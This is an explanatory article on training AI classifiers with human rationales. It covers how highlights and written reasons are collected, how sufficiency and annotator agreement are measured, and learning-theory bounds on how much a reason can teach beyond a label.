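# Training AI models on human rationales to improve decision accuracy

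## What a human rationale is and how it can enter training

Many AI models learn to make judgements from examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews marked positive or photographs marked fake. A human rationale is the reason a person gives for such a label. The person may highlight words in the review, outline a region of the photograph, or write the reason out. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes rationales as the kind of data collected by asking people why a data point has its label. Researchers collect them hoping that a model trained on both labels and rationales will judge more accurately, or need fewer examples, than one trained on labels alone. Results are mixed, and depend a lot on the kind of rationale and where it enters training.

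### One question, annotated in different ways

MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, contains a short story about a girl named Susan who plans a birthday party. She calls all of her friends, and she has five. One is sick, but all five come to the party. One question is how many people Susan called, and the task is to judge whether a proposed answer, here "5", is true or false. The test suite *SuperGLUE* (2019) uses the same story with a harder question, whether the sick friend recovered, for which "Yes, she was at Susan's party" counts as true.

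The record about the phone calls can carry more or less information:

| Annotation | What the training data contain besides the story, question and answer |
|---|---|
| Label only | True |
| Label and highlight | True, with marks on the evidence, including "she has five friends" |
| Label and written rationale | True, because Susan called all of her friends and there are five of them |

MultiRC has labels and highlights but no written rationales, so the last row shows an invented one.

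Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used this record to show how much a human highlight can help. Their model first selects words from the text, then judges the answer from those words alone. Its own selection left out how many friends Susan has, and it judged "5" to be false. When the researchers replaced that selection with the human highlight, the same model judged "5" to be true. Human highlights also helped across MultiRC, where a standard language model scored 74 percent on the human-selected evidence and 68 percent on the full texts. The experiment doesn't resolve the harder problem of how a model can learn something from training highlights that carries over to new texts, which normally have none.

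A written rationale can include information that a highlight cannot, such as a fact missing from the input text. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with rationales, gives the example of two sentences labeled "contradiction". In one, a white race dog runs on a track, and in the other, he runs around his yard. A highlight could mark the track and the yard, but the annotator's written reason, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", is a fact that appears in neither sentence. Some datasets fall between highlights and free text because their annotators write under constraints, for instance by building a chain of single facts that leads to the answer.

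Highlights also show where the answer is but leave the inference to the reader. In Hugging Face's *eraser_multi_rc*, a public copy of the MultiRC records, one question asks what a judge told a Mr. Thorndike about the law. The answer "The law is not vindictive" is labeled true and "It was vindictive" is labeled false, but both records have the same three evidence sentences highlighted. The dataset's history probably explains this. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, MultiRC's creators originally collected the highlights to check that each question needs more than one sentence to answer.

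Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that evidence alone does not explain anything, because it doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. Tan's other worry, which also applies to written reasons, is that people can often label correctly without being able to explain why. Most drivers can predict that the car will start when they turn the key, but few could describe the mechanism.

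For images, the counterpart of a highlight is a human saliency map, an image-sized map of the regions that people marked as the basis of their decision. A rationale can also apply to a whole task rather than a single record. *ER-Test* (2022) describes using one list of words for a task, with a program marking every occurrence of those words in the data as important (or as unimportant). This saves a great deal of labour but ignores a word's role in a particular text.

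### What a label leaves open

In supervised training, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. For each training example, it outputs a probability for every possible label. The loss is a single number that measures the gap between this output and the human label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For Susan's five calls, where the correct label is "true", this loss is about 0.11 if the model gives that label a probability of 90 percent and 2.30 if it gives only 10 percent. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss. Label-only training uses only inputs and final labels, and is the baseline that any use of rationales must improve on.

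Many different rules can produce the same label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, call this the credit assignment problem. Any number of features in a text might account for its label, and the learning algorithm has to find out which ones did. In the Susan example, a model could arrive at "true" by working out whom she called, or by following the rule that an answer is true whenever its number occurs somewhere in the story. Both rules give the right label here, so the loss on this record cannot separate them. Separating them requires a different record, such as one that asks how many friends were sick and proposes "5".

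The second rule is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models to classify pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and deliberately added shortcuts to the images. In one version, a coloured square in the upper-left corner matched the class in up to 95 percent of the training images. The stronger this match, the better the ordinary model did on new images with the same pattern, and the worse it did when the researchers assigned the squares at random. The random version is a shifted test, one whose data differ from the training data so that the shortcut stops working. An ordinary test would have ranked the models that relied most on the shortcut highest.

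To find out which evidence a model relies on, researchers compute an attribution, a score for how much each word or pixel contributed to the output. One simple attribution is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a given pixel. In language models, attention weights are another candidate. The model builds its representation of each word by mixing in the representations of other words, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. They require no extra computation, but a large weight on a word does not prove that the word decided the answer.

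### Target, input or prior

Hase and Bansal bring order to the many ways of using rationales by writing training as an inference about the parameters:

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

X stands for the inputs, Y for the labels and θ for the parameters. The goal of training is to find the θ with the highest probability given the data. On the right-hand side, p(Y | X, θ) measures how well a model with these parameters predicts the labels, and the prior p(θ) expresses which models are acceptable before training. A rationale can be added to Y as another target, added to X as another input, or used to shape the prior.

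When the rationale is a *target*, the model has to predict it in addition to the label. *Less Is Moral* (2026), a paper on detecting moral values in text, uses highlights as the rationales. Part of its model estimates the probability that a human annotator marked each word. The loss compares each estimate with the actual mark, 1 or 0, and averages the results. A further term penalises jumps in the estimates between neighbouring words, so that the model predicts connected phrases. The final summary of the text then weights words unequally, with the aim of favouring the evidence that people identified.

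Models can also be trained to produce written rationales. In 2021, Hase and Bansal found that this had not improved task accuracy in any of the studies they cited. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports better results, but only one of the training methods it compared consistently beat training on labels alone.

A model can also receive rationales as input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) studies language model prompts that contain a few solved examples, each with a written reason for its answer, followed by the new case. On classification-style benchmarks, these prompts often gave higher accuracy than similar prompts without reasons. This is not strictly training, because the model's parameters don't change.

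If a model needs a human reason as input for each new case, a person must study the case first and might as well label it. Free-form reasons also tend to reveal the label outright. Hase and Bansal warn that researchers could then mistake the work of human labellers for an improvement in the model. Solved examples in a prompt avoid this because their reasons belong to old cases. Hase and Bansal propose that the model retrieve reasons people gave for earlier cases, and they tested this mainly on an artificial counting task.

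*Prior.* A rationale in this role need not appear in the model's inputs or outputs. It limits which models training may end up with. If one takes the negative logarithm of the formula above, the product becomes a sum of two terms, the familiar label loss and a penalty on parameters that the prior disfavours. An explanation loss works as a penalty of this sort. In the version that Dembinsky and colleagues describe, training minimises

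label loss + λ · (gap between the model's attribution and the human rationale)

where the number λ sets how much the second term counts. Suppose a model classifies a coat correctly by means of the coloured square. Its label loss is low, but its attribution lies in the corner of the image while the rationale covers the coat, so the second term is high.

To use a rationale as a prior, researchers need what Hase and Bansal call an interpretation, a rule that translates the rationale into a statement about the model. One highlight permits several interpretations, and annotators who highlight "five" have not said which they mean. Researchers can require high attribution on the marked words, or only low attribution on the rest. Zaidan and colleagues instead required their classifier to become less confident after they deleted marked words.

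Results vary. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) covers earlier work that pushed attention weights towards human highlights. One study found accuracy gains of 0.4 to 3 percent on three tasks whose test data resembled the training data. Another found that the guidance does not necessarily help on data from a different domain.

The roles are also less distinct than the formula suggests. Hase and Bansal show this with a model whose only parameter is the slope of a line. A teacher who wants a certain slope can copy one data point and give the copy a new target value that makes that slope the best fit. Changing the prior on the slope achieves exactly the same result. For large neural networks this remains an analogy, and the choice of role can make a practical difference.

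### Better at what?

A paper that reports a benefit from rationales may have measured any of several things. The simplest is the model's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. An accuracy figure has to be read together with the test data used, because a model that stops relying on a shortcut can lose accuracy on ordinary test data, where the shortcut still works, and gain accuracy on data from a different distribution.

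The quality of a model's explanations is separate from its accuracy. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches what people would point to, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what drives the output. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout and Zhang (2019) had crowd workers compare passages that two text classifiers had selected to support their decisions. The workers judged that the classifier trained with human rationales gave better support, which is evidence of plausibility. A model could do better in this comparison without classifying more accurately and without basing its decisions on the passages it displays.

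Dembinsky and colleagues measured these outcomes together and found that they did not reliably improve together. Penalties on attribution increased the share that fell on the relevant object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Using the rationale to change the training images, for example by showing only the clothing, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither better-placed attribution nor higher accuracy reliably came with more faithful explanations. The shortcuts in this experiment were artificial, so the exact numbers may not transfer to real ones, but there is no obvious reason why agreement with human marks would be a safer guide with real shortcuts.

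Another measure is the accuracy of a person who decides with the model's help. Rating an explanation, as the crowd workers did, is a different task from making the decision. A doctor may overrule a model that is right, or accept a wrong answer because the explanation looks sensible. More plausible explanations could make the second mistake more common. The goal is complementary performance, where the person and the model together decide more accurately than either does alone. Establishing this requires testing people as they make decisions with the model, because gains in model accuracy or plausibility are not enough to show it.

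### From film reviews to AI judges

Work on "annotator rationales" began in 2007, when Zaidan and colleagues used highlighted phrases in film reviews to train a simple classifier. Researchers later used rationales to supervise the attention weights of neural networks, and crowdsourcing gave them far more data. The e-SNLI dataset, for example, has rationales for about 569,000 records. Language models then began to write passable rationales themselves. Dhaini and colleagues found that rationales from a separate language model remained competitive with human ones, so there is now a cheaper alternative to human rationales. A newer use for human rationales is checking AI judges, which are models that compare or score the answers of other models. Some of these judges are reward models, whose scores are used to train another model. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the reasons given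 by AI judges with those of human experts. In one case, a user claims that a British politician admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The experts preferred the second of two replies and listed three faults in the first, including an unsupported claim. The language model DeepSeek-R1 preferred the first reply, praised its speculation and gave none of the experts' three reasons. Other cases in the paper illustrate how training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse, and how training it on reasons as well can prevent this.

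## Collecting rationales and measuring their quality

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, then highlight words and phrases that gave a reason to see the film or avoid it, marking enough to be convincing. Later projects changed nearly every part of these instructions, including who chooses the label and how much to mark. These choices affect the rationales, and asking for a rationale can also change the labels.

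### What annotators do and what researchers keep

Researchers usually store a highlight as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for each unmarked one. Which words people mark depends on the instructions. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, used two wordings. For film and customer reviews, they asked people to mark all the words that were evidence for their label. For common-sense questions, they asked people to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in their answer. They hoped this wording would produce short, precise highlights, but people still marked 33 percent of the words on average, slightly more than in the reviews, perhaps because it is harder to say which words of a question point to its answer.

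Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose the label themselves. Most rationale datasets are built by giving annotators the correct label and asking them to justify it, which is risky because people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. They had three crowd workers label each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and kept the majority label. If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label. The researchers tried to have the same workers label and highlight each post, but this wasn't always possible, so some highlights come from people who never labelled the post. The average post had 23 words, of which workers highlighted between five and six. The researchers averaged the workers' highlights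 for each word, then turned the averages into weights that add up to 1, the same form as a model's attention weights.

Normal posts in HateXplain have no highlights, so every word gets the same weight. Nothing in particular makes a post normal, so the researchers had no obvious alternative. Neutral reviews have the same problem, and Jakobsen and colleagues left them out. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes dropping neutral tweets for the same reason. Leaving out neutral texts keeps the data tidy, but the rationales then don't help a model that has to recognise such texts in practice.

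Some highlights are a by-product of other work. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses highlights from US cancer registries, where software reads pathology reports and assigns a code for the site of the cancer. Specialists check about a tenth of the coded reports. If they disagree with the software's first choice, they enter the correct site and highlight the text that supports it. This produced 99,125 rationales, which cover about 4 percent of the words in their reports. Highlighting adds little work to the checking that the registries already do, but it yields rationales mainly for reports that the software got wrong, so the rationales may not be typical.

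People can give rationales for images by drawing on them. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) showed 363 crowd workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic. Workers decided which was which, then painted over the regions that supported their decision, with no limit on size or location. To build a human saliency map, the researchers averaged the drawings of only those people who had answered correctly, blurred the result slightly and scaled it from 0 to 1. The brightest areas are those that most of these people marked. The team later used the maps in an explanation loss.

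An eye tracker can record where people look while they decide, so they don't have to mark anything. Researchers can combine the recorded positions and durations into weights for words or image regions. Gaze is weaker evidence of a reason than a deliberate mark, since people also look at a word because it is rare or badly printed. Jakobsen and colleagues collected highlights for 263 film-review sentences from an existing eye-tracking dataset, so it should be possible to compare gaze and highlights directly for those sentences.

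Written reasons let people explain more freely, but someone has to read them to check them. Partly for this reason, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked crowd workers for excerpts in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016). The workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search and pasted in two or three sentences from the page as support. Software can immediately check whether such an excerpt appears on the page. But some pages, such as those made up mostly of images, contain no text worth pasting. In those cases, about 10 percent of the total, workers typed a fixed phrase instead.

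The same researchers did ask for written reasons when they had a second worker review the first one's judgement. In one example, the first worker had rated a page "definitely relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt. The reviewer lowered this to "probably relevant" and wrote that the site lists dog rescue organisations, that it is Australian, and that the searcher probably wanted one in the US. The researchers kept such answers whole, but this one splits into three points. Anyone can check the first two against the page, but the third is a guess, since the description of the search mentions no country. Splitting reasons this way shows which parts are facts. It also lets a program count how many of an expert's points a model's answer covers, and that count can serve as a reward in training.

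### Giving reasons can improve the labels

Boyd and colleagues modelled their face experiment on an earlier study in which people judged pairs of faces without marking anything and were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When marking was required, accuracy was 69.2 percent. Boyd and colleagues credit the marking, which they regard as the only difference in the procedure. But the two studies had different participants, and marking also made people spend more time on each pair. The extra time alone may have improved accuracy. Testing this would take a third group that has to look for just as long but marks nothing.

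Even with 69.2 percent accuracy, many of the drawings behind the saliency maps may come from people who guessed correctly. If people either know the answer or guess at random, about 38 percent knew and another 31 percent guessed correctly. On this crude assumption, guessers made over 40 percent of the drawings behind the maps. Averaging several drawings per image will dilute their influence but won't remove it.

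McDonnell and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running their task with and without excerpts on the same 700 web pages. They collected five judgements per page in each version and checked them against existing expert judgements. A single worker was right 65 percent of the time without an excerpt and 80 percent with one. Combining five workers' judgements, by majority vote or a similar method, gave accuracies of up to 86 percent without excerpts and 92 percent with them. Workers also agreed with one another more often when they gave excerpts. This comparison ignored the content of the excerpts, so merely asking for them seems to have been enough to improve the judgements.

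They argue that a bare label is easy to click without thinking. Finding an excerpt that plausibly supports a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly, and a bad excerpt is easy to spot. They tested this explanation only indirectly, through the quality of the labels.

Providing an excerpt added surprisingly little time for experienced workers. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, rationales doubled the annotation time, but those annotators marked many phrases in each review. They were also an author and two students, who may have been more careful than people paid by the task. The two-second difference describes only the 8 percent of workers who reached 20 tasks, and they did about half of all the judging. Newcomers took longer to reach their usual speed on the version with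 excerpts.

Pay may have confounded the comparison, because both versions paid five cents. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer account of the experiment, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked like more work. If those were the careless ones, accuracy in that version would rise even if nobody thought harder. The team checked whether experience explained the gain, using the 43 percent of the data that had survived a data loss. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 74.7 percent among inexperienced workers and from 63 to 78.5 percent among experienced ones, so experience probably wasn't the cause, but this check can't rule out a difference in carefulness.

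Judgements cost the same with or without excerpts, so three with excerpts cost less than five without, and they were also more accurate, at close to 90 percent. When a second worker reviewed the first one's label and excerpt, the pair reached 85 percent accuracy, and with four reviewers accuracy was 96 percent. Reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first workers' mistakes and introduced none of their own.

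The excerpts can also help to filter labels. When McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgements whose excerpts shared little text with those of other workers, accuracy with five workers rose from 92 to 96 percent. Filtering may not improve accuracy in other datasets. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgements with the same general design for *Crowd vs. Expert*, and the team later reported that the filters lowered accuracy on that data.

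Most experiments on training with rationales would miss any improvement in annotators' accuracy that comes from giving reasons. Their label-only baseline uses the same labels without the rationales, so it would benefit from that improvement too. A fair test of the whole practice would compare a model trained on labels from people who gave reasons with one trained on labels from people who didn't.

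### Sufficiency and its two faults

Researchers often want to know whether a highlight contains enough evidence for its label. The usual measure is sufficiency, which compares a model's confidence in the label before and after everything outside the highlight is gone:

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

Here x is the full text, r is the highlighted part alone, and p(y | ·) is the probability that the model gives to the label y. Take the story about Susan's phone calls and suppose that a model gives the correct label, "true", a probability of 0.80 when it reads everything. These numbers are invented:

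| What the model reads | Probability of "true" | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentences about her calls and her five friends | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Only the sentence about the presents | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Only a highlight that leaves out confusing details | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Confusingly, a low value is good. A value near zero means the model does almost as well with the highlight alone as with the full text. A high value means the model needs words outside the highlight, and a negative value means those words make it do worse.

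Metzner and colleagues reverse the scale by treating negative differences as zero and subtracting the difference from 1, so the three rows would score 0.95, 0.55 and 1. They also use the label that the model predicts from the full report instead of the correct one. A highlight can then score well by supporting a wrong prediction. Papers call both versions "sufficiency", so a high score in one paper can mean the opposite of a high score in another.

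A related measure, comprehensiveness, is how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted text is deleted. If it hardly drops, the remaining text also contained enough evidence. This happens easily in a long report that names the diagnosis several times, and it doesn't mean the highlight is wrong.

Both measures depend on the model as well as the highlight. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports sufficiency for four language models on the same human highlights. The values were mostly positive for BERT and negative overall for its successor, ModernBERT. Because the highlights were the same, ModernBERT's lower, and therefore better, scores don't reflect better work by the annotators.

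Part of the trouble is that the model was trained on complete texts, and a highlight on its own is only a few fragments. The model's confidence may drop because the input is unfamiliar, even if the fragments contain all the evidence. Carton and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the unmarked words in two ways, by deleting them or by replacing each with a placeholder. Both versions keep the same evidence, but a model trained on full texts was less accurate with placeholders than with deletion on all three datasets they tried. Testing such a model on highlights alone makes rationales look less sufficient than they are.

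The obvious remedy is to train the model on cut-down texts too. When Carton and colleagues did so, the two ways of removing words gave almost identical results. But this creates the opposite problem, label leakage, where a rationale reveals the label through its form or wording instead of through evidence. In e-SNLI, annotators explained whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their instructions depended on the label they had chosen. If the instructions for one label allow highlights only in the second sentence, a model trained on the highlights can learn to recognise that label from their position, without understanding either sentence. Carton and colleagues think leakage is the likely reason their model reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on e-SNLI highlights.

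Labels would leak even more simply in HateXplain, where only normal posts have no highlights. A model given the highlights as input could identify a normal post by its lack of them. Written rationales can leak the label through their wording, for instance if annotators tend to begin their reasons for one label with the same phrase.

Carton and colleagues suggest that the true value of a set of rationales lies between two estimates, both of which measure a model's accuracy when unmarked words are deleted. The low estimate comes from a model trained only on full texts, and the high one from a model also trained on highlights. For MultiRC, both estimates were above the accuracy on full texts, so the highlights probably contain useful evidence. For FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, the possible gain was small. For e-SNLI, the range was too wide to say much, because it ran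 from below the accuracy on full texts to nearly perfect accuracy.

A good score also doesn't guarantee that a rationale will help in training. Sufficiency did not reliably predict gains from attention penalties, and selecting cancer-report rationales by sufficiency gave inconsistent results.

### When annotators mark different words

Annotators who agree on a label often disagree about the evidence. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on HateXplain with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlights. For a Portuguese dataset in which two experts labelled comments about Brazilian politicians, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights. Expertise may explain some of the difference, but the experts also chose between two labels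 instead of three.

Some of this disagreement looks meaningful. One HateXplain post insults people who support immigration and Muslim refugees. Two workers called it hate speech. The third called it offensive and was the only one to mark the word "idiot". This worker may have read the post more as an insult to political opponents than as an attack on a religious group.

Before training, researchers usually have to merge different annotators' highlights of the same text into one. They can keep every word that anyone marked (the union), only the words that everyone marked (the intersection), or the words that a majority marked. To avoid choosing among these rules, they can average the highlights, which gives a word marked by one of three people a weight of a third.

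Some evidence favours the union of annotators' highlights over the intersection. Carton and colleagues found on MultiRC that dropping words from human highlights hurt a model's accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* compares union and intersection on HateXplain, using four models trained with a penalty that pushed their attention towards the highlights. It reports the results as ratios to the label-only score. The ratios mostly favour the union, and the paper concludes that including disputed words helps.

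The final scores look different. The table shows the ratios converted back into F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Union: labels only → with highlights | Intersection: labels only → with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Pythia | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.62 |
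| GPT-Neo | 0.54 → 0.55 | 0.54 → 0.55 |

Models trained with the intersection of the highlights score as well as those trained with the union, or slightly better. The union shows larger gains for Pythia and ModernBERT because its label-only models scored lower. Label-only scores should be the same for both versions of the dataset, since the posts and labels are the same and these models never see the highlights. The gap of 0.05 between ModernBERT's label-only scores is presumably chance variation, as there were only three training runs per setting, and it is larger than any difference between the final scores. The union had better sufficiency on all four models, but it also keeps more of the text, so its results are more likely to be close to those from the full text.

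Muscato and colleagues compared the union of annotators' highlights with a majority vote. On HateXplain, a training method that penalises misplaced attention reached 69.6 percent accuracy with the majority highlights and 67.4 percent with the union. A method that first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the highlights reached 70.4 percent with the majority highlights and 70.3 percent with the union. On the Portuguese data, the attention method reached 90.4 percent with the majority highlights, 89.7 percent with the union and 90.4 percent with randomly sampled words, which is some evidence that the choice of words did not affect accuracy. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but none of these results suggests that the union makes models more accurate.

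The labels may be too unreliable to settle such small differences. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), who developed the attention method in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, examined the 597 of the 1,922 HateXplain test posts on which their model's prediction differed from the dataset's label. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection judged 335 of these cases to be problematic, including posts labelled "normal" that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only these disagreements, so we don't know how many of the labels the model matched are also bad.

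One response is to make annotators agree. Three annotators marked each post in *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in Hindi, Telugu and English. Their initial agreement was 61 to 80 percent, and it rose after guidance sessions and a second round of marking. This process can remove careless mistakes, but it can also teach people to mark what the organisers would have marked, and the agreement figure can't be used to tell these effects apart.

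### Whose reasons

The choice of annotators matters if people reasonably differ about evidence. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 people in six groups, combining two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group labelled and highlighted each text. The researchers kept only the texts that all six people had labelled the same way, to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels. In two of the three datasets, fewer than half of the texts met this condition.

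The highlights still differed. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on reviews. People can highlight different words without anyone being wrong. For example, the agreed answer to a common-sense question about where you would find people standing in a line outside is "bus depot", but one person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

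The researchers also computed attributions for 16 language models trained on labels alone. The attributions generally matched the highlights of older and White annotators best. The differences were modest, with the best- and worst-matched groups about 0.05 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 and an average match of 0.29. Each text had only one annotator per group, and each annotator saw about ten texts, so individual habits account for some of the variation. The ethnic categories were also imprecise. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers replaced these participants.

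Checking a model's accuracy for each group would not have revealed this pattern, because models that agreed well with a group's labels did not necessarily agree with its highlights. Jakobsen and colleagues did not train models on the highlights, so it remains open whether rationales from a narrow group of annotators would make a model less accurate for everyone else.

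## Why a reason can teach a model more than a label

Asking annotators for reasons can make their labels more accurate, but reasons may also help a model when the labels stay the same. One way to see why is to compare how much information a label and a reason contain. Information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

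Suppose a film-review classifier works with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and only ten of them determine whether a review is positive. A positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit, and less if the answer is predictable. If 90 percent of reviews are positive, the average label carries about half a bit. A person who names the ten words picks one set out of

C(1000, 10) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³

possible sets, which takes log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits. If every set is equally likely at the start, no learning method can reliably identify the ten words from fewer than about 78 labels.

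A single highlight teaches the model much less than this, because the annotator marks words in only one review, which may contain just one or two of the ten. If each highlight revealed one of the ten at random, seeing them all would take about 29 reviews on average.

### From bits to training examples

Suppose the classifier gives each of the d words a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the rule is called a sparse linear rule. The number of examples needed to learn such a rule depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. A standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way.

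If the relevant words are known, the VC dimension is k, or 10 in the example. If they are unknown, *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (Abramovich and Grinshtein, 2017) proves that it lies between k·log₂(2d/k) and 2k·log₂(ed/k), where e ≈ 2.718. That gives 76 to 162 in the example. The number of training examples required for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so knowing the words should reduce the number required by a factor of about 8 to 16. In general, the requirement falls from order k·log(d/k) to order k. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) shows that order k·log(d/k) yes-or-no answers are also enough to estimate the weights, even if many are wrong at random.

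The saving grows slowly, with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 100,000 words raises the lower figure from 76 to 143.

The advantage can also disappear as data accumulate. Ndaoud (2020), in *Scaled minimax optimality in high-dimensional linear regression*, studies rules that predict a number instead of a class. With n examples and noise of standard deviation σ, the best achievable squared error in the weights is approximately

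- 2σ²k·ln(ed/k) / n if the relevant features are unknown
- σ²k / n if they are known

In the example, the first is about 11 times the second. But the gap closes if every relevant weight is larger than about σ·√(2·ln(ed/k) / n), because a good algorithm can then find the relevant features by itself. This threshold is 0.11σ with 1,000 examples and 0.03σ with 10,000, so naming the features helps most when there are few labels or the effects are weak.

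All these comparisons assume that the person names the right words, that the learning algorithm can use them, and that it had not already learned that they matter, but any of these assumptions can be false.

### Named features, right and wrong

Using a highlight is fairly simple for a linear classifier. Ordinary training penalises large weights equally for all words. In *Learning with feature feedback*, Poulis and Dasgupta (2017) reduced the penalty for highlighted words. If those are the relevant words, the usual bound on the gap between training error and test error shrinks, because the irrelevant words contribute less to it. In tests on six text collections, simulated highlights helped considerably when there were few labelled documents. When there were many, highlights that included weakly predictive words could do some harm.

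In a small study of what people select, five annotators labelled 50 newsgroup posts. In four of the five categories, the words they chose predicted the category better than the words they passed over. In posts about the Middle East, for example, a chosen word pointed to the right category 98 percent of the time on average, compared with 74 percent for the other words. The exception was items for sale, where the figure was 63 percent for chosen words and 76 percent for the others, because some annotators confused these posts with posts about cars or computer graphics.

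A person can also explain a correction by naming a difference. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a program classifies a seahorse as a mammal and offers the horse as a similar animal. The person replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This difference only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It does not separate all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too.

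Suppose that all the animals fall into m such groups, that each group has a single label, and that one yes-or-no feature separates any two groups with different labels. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm then satisfies

total number of mistakes ≤ m²

regardless of how many features exist. The proof is short. The program keeps a list of rules, each consisting of one or more conditions. After a mistake, it either starts a new rule with one condition or adds one condition to an existing rule, so the number of mistakes equals the number of conditions in the list. No group ever gets more than one rule, because a group's rule always covers all of its members. Each condition added to a rule excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than m conditions. At most m rules with at most m conditions each gives m².

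The logarithm of the number of features no longer appears here because the person names the useful feature directly. Reasons can also save computing time, since some of the concepts this algorithm learns easily are computationally hard to learn from labels alone. In one run on 101 animals with seven labels and 21 features, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it stopped making any. A program stood in for the person in that run and picked a separating feature at random.

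Real annotators sometimes give wrong reasons, and some cases, like the platypus, break sensible rules. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow for a number of exceptions, q, of which at most s mislead the program in the same way. Their bound is

total number of mistakes ≤ (m + q)·((s + 1)(m − 1) + q + 2)

With ten groups and no exceptions, this gives 110. Five exceptions raise it to 375 if each misleads the program in a different way, and to 915 if all five mislead it in the same way. These are worst cases, but they suggest that errors from a misconception shared by many annotators do more harm than the same number of scattered errors.

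### Reasons as limits on the model

Rationales can also serve as a prior, by restricting which models are acceptable. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, calculate the value of such restrictions. For a sample of cases, a person states what the model's attribution should look like, for instance that the output should respond more to one word than to another. Training then looks for the model h with the fewest errors on n labelled examples, among those that violate these statements by at most τ on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases satisfies

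err(h) ≤ err(best model in H(τ − ε)) + 2·R(H(τ + ε)) + 2·√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

H(τ) is the set of models whose average violation over all possible cases is at most τ. The formula includes the margin ε because people explain only a sample of cases. R measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n examples, so a high R means a greater risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data. Without explanations, almost the same formula holds with the full set of models in place of the restricted ones.

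Good explanations reduce the second term by shrinking the set of models, which makes the set worse at fitting random labels. A wrong or overly strict explanation can increase the first term by excluding the best model. If labels are scarce, the trade-off can still be favourable even when the explanations are imperfect.

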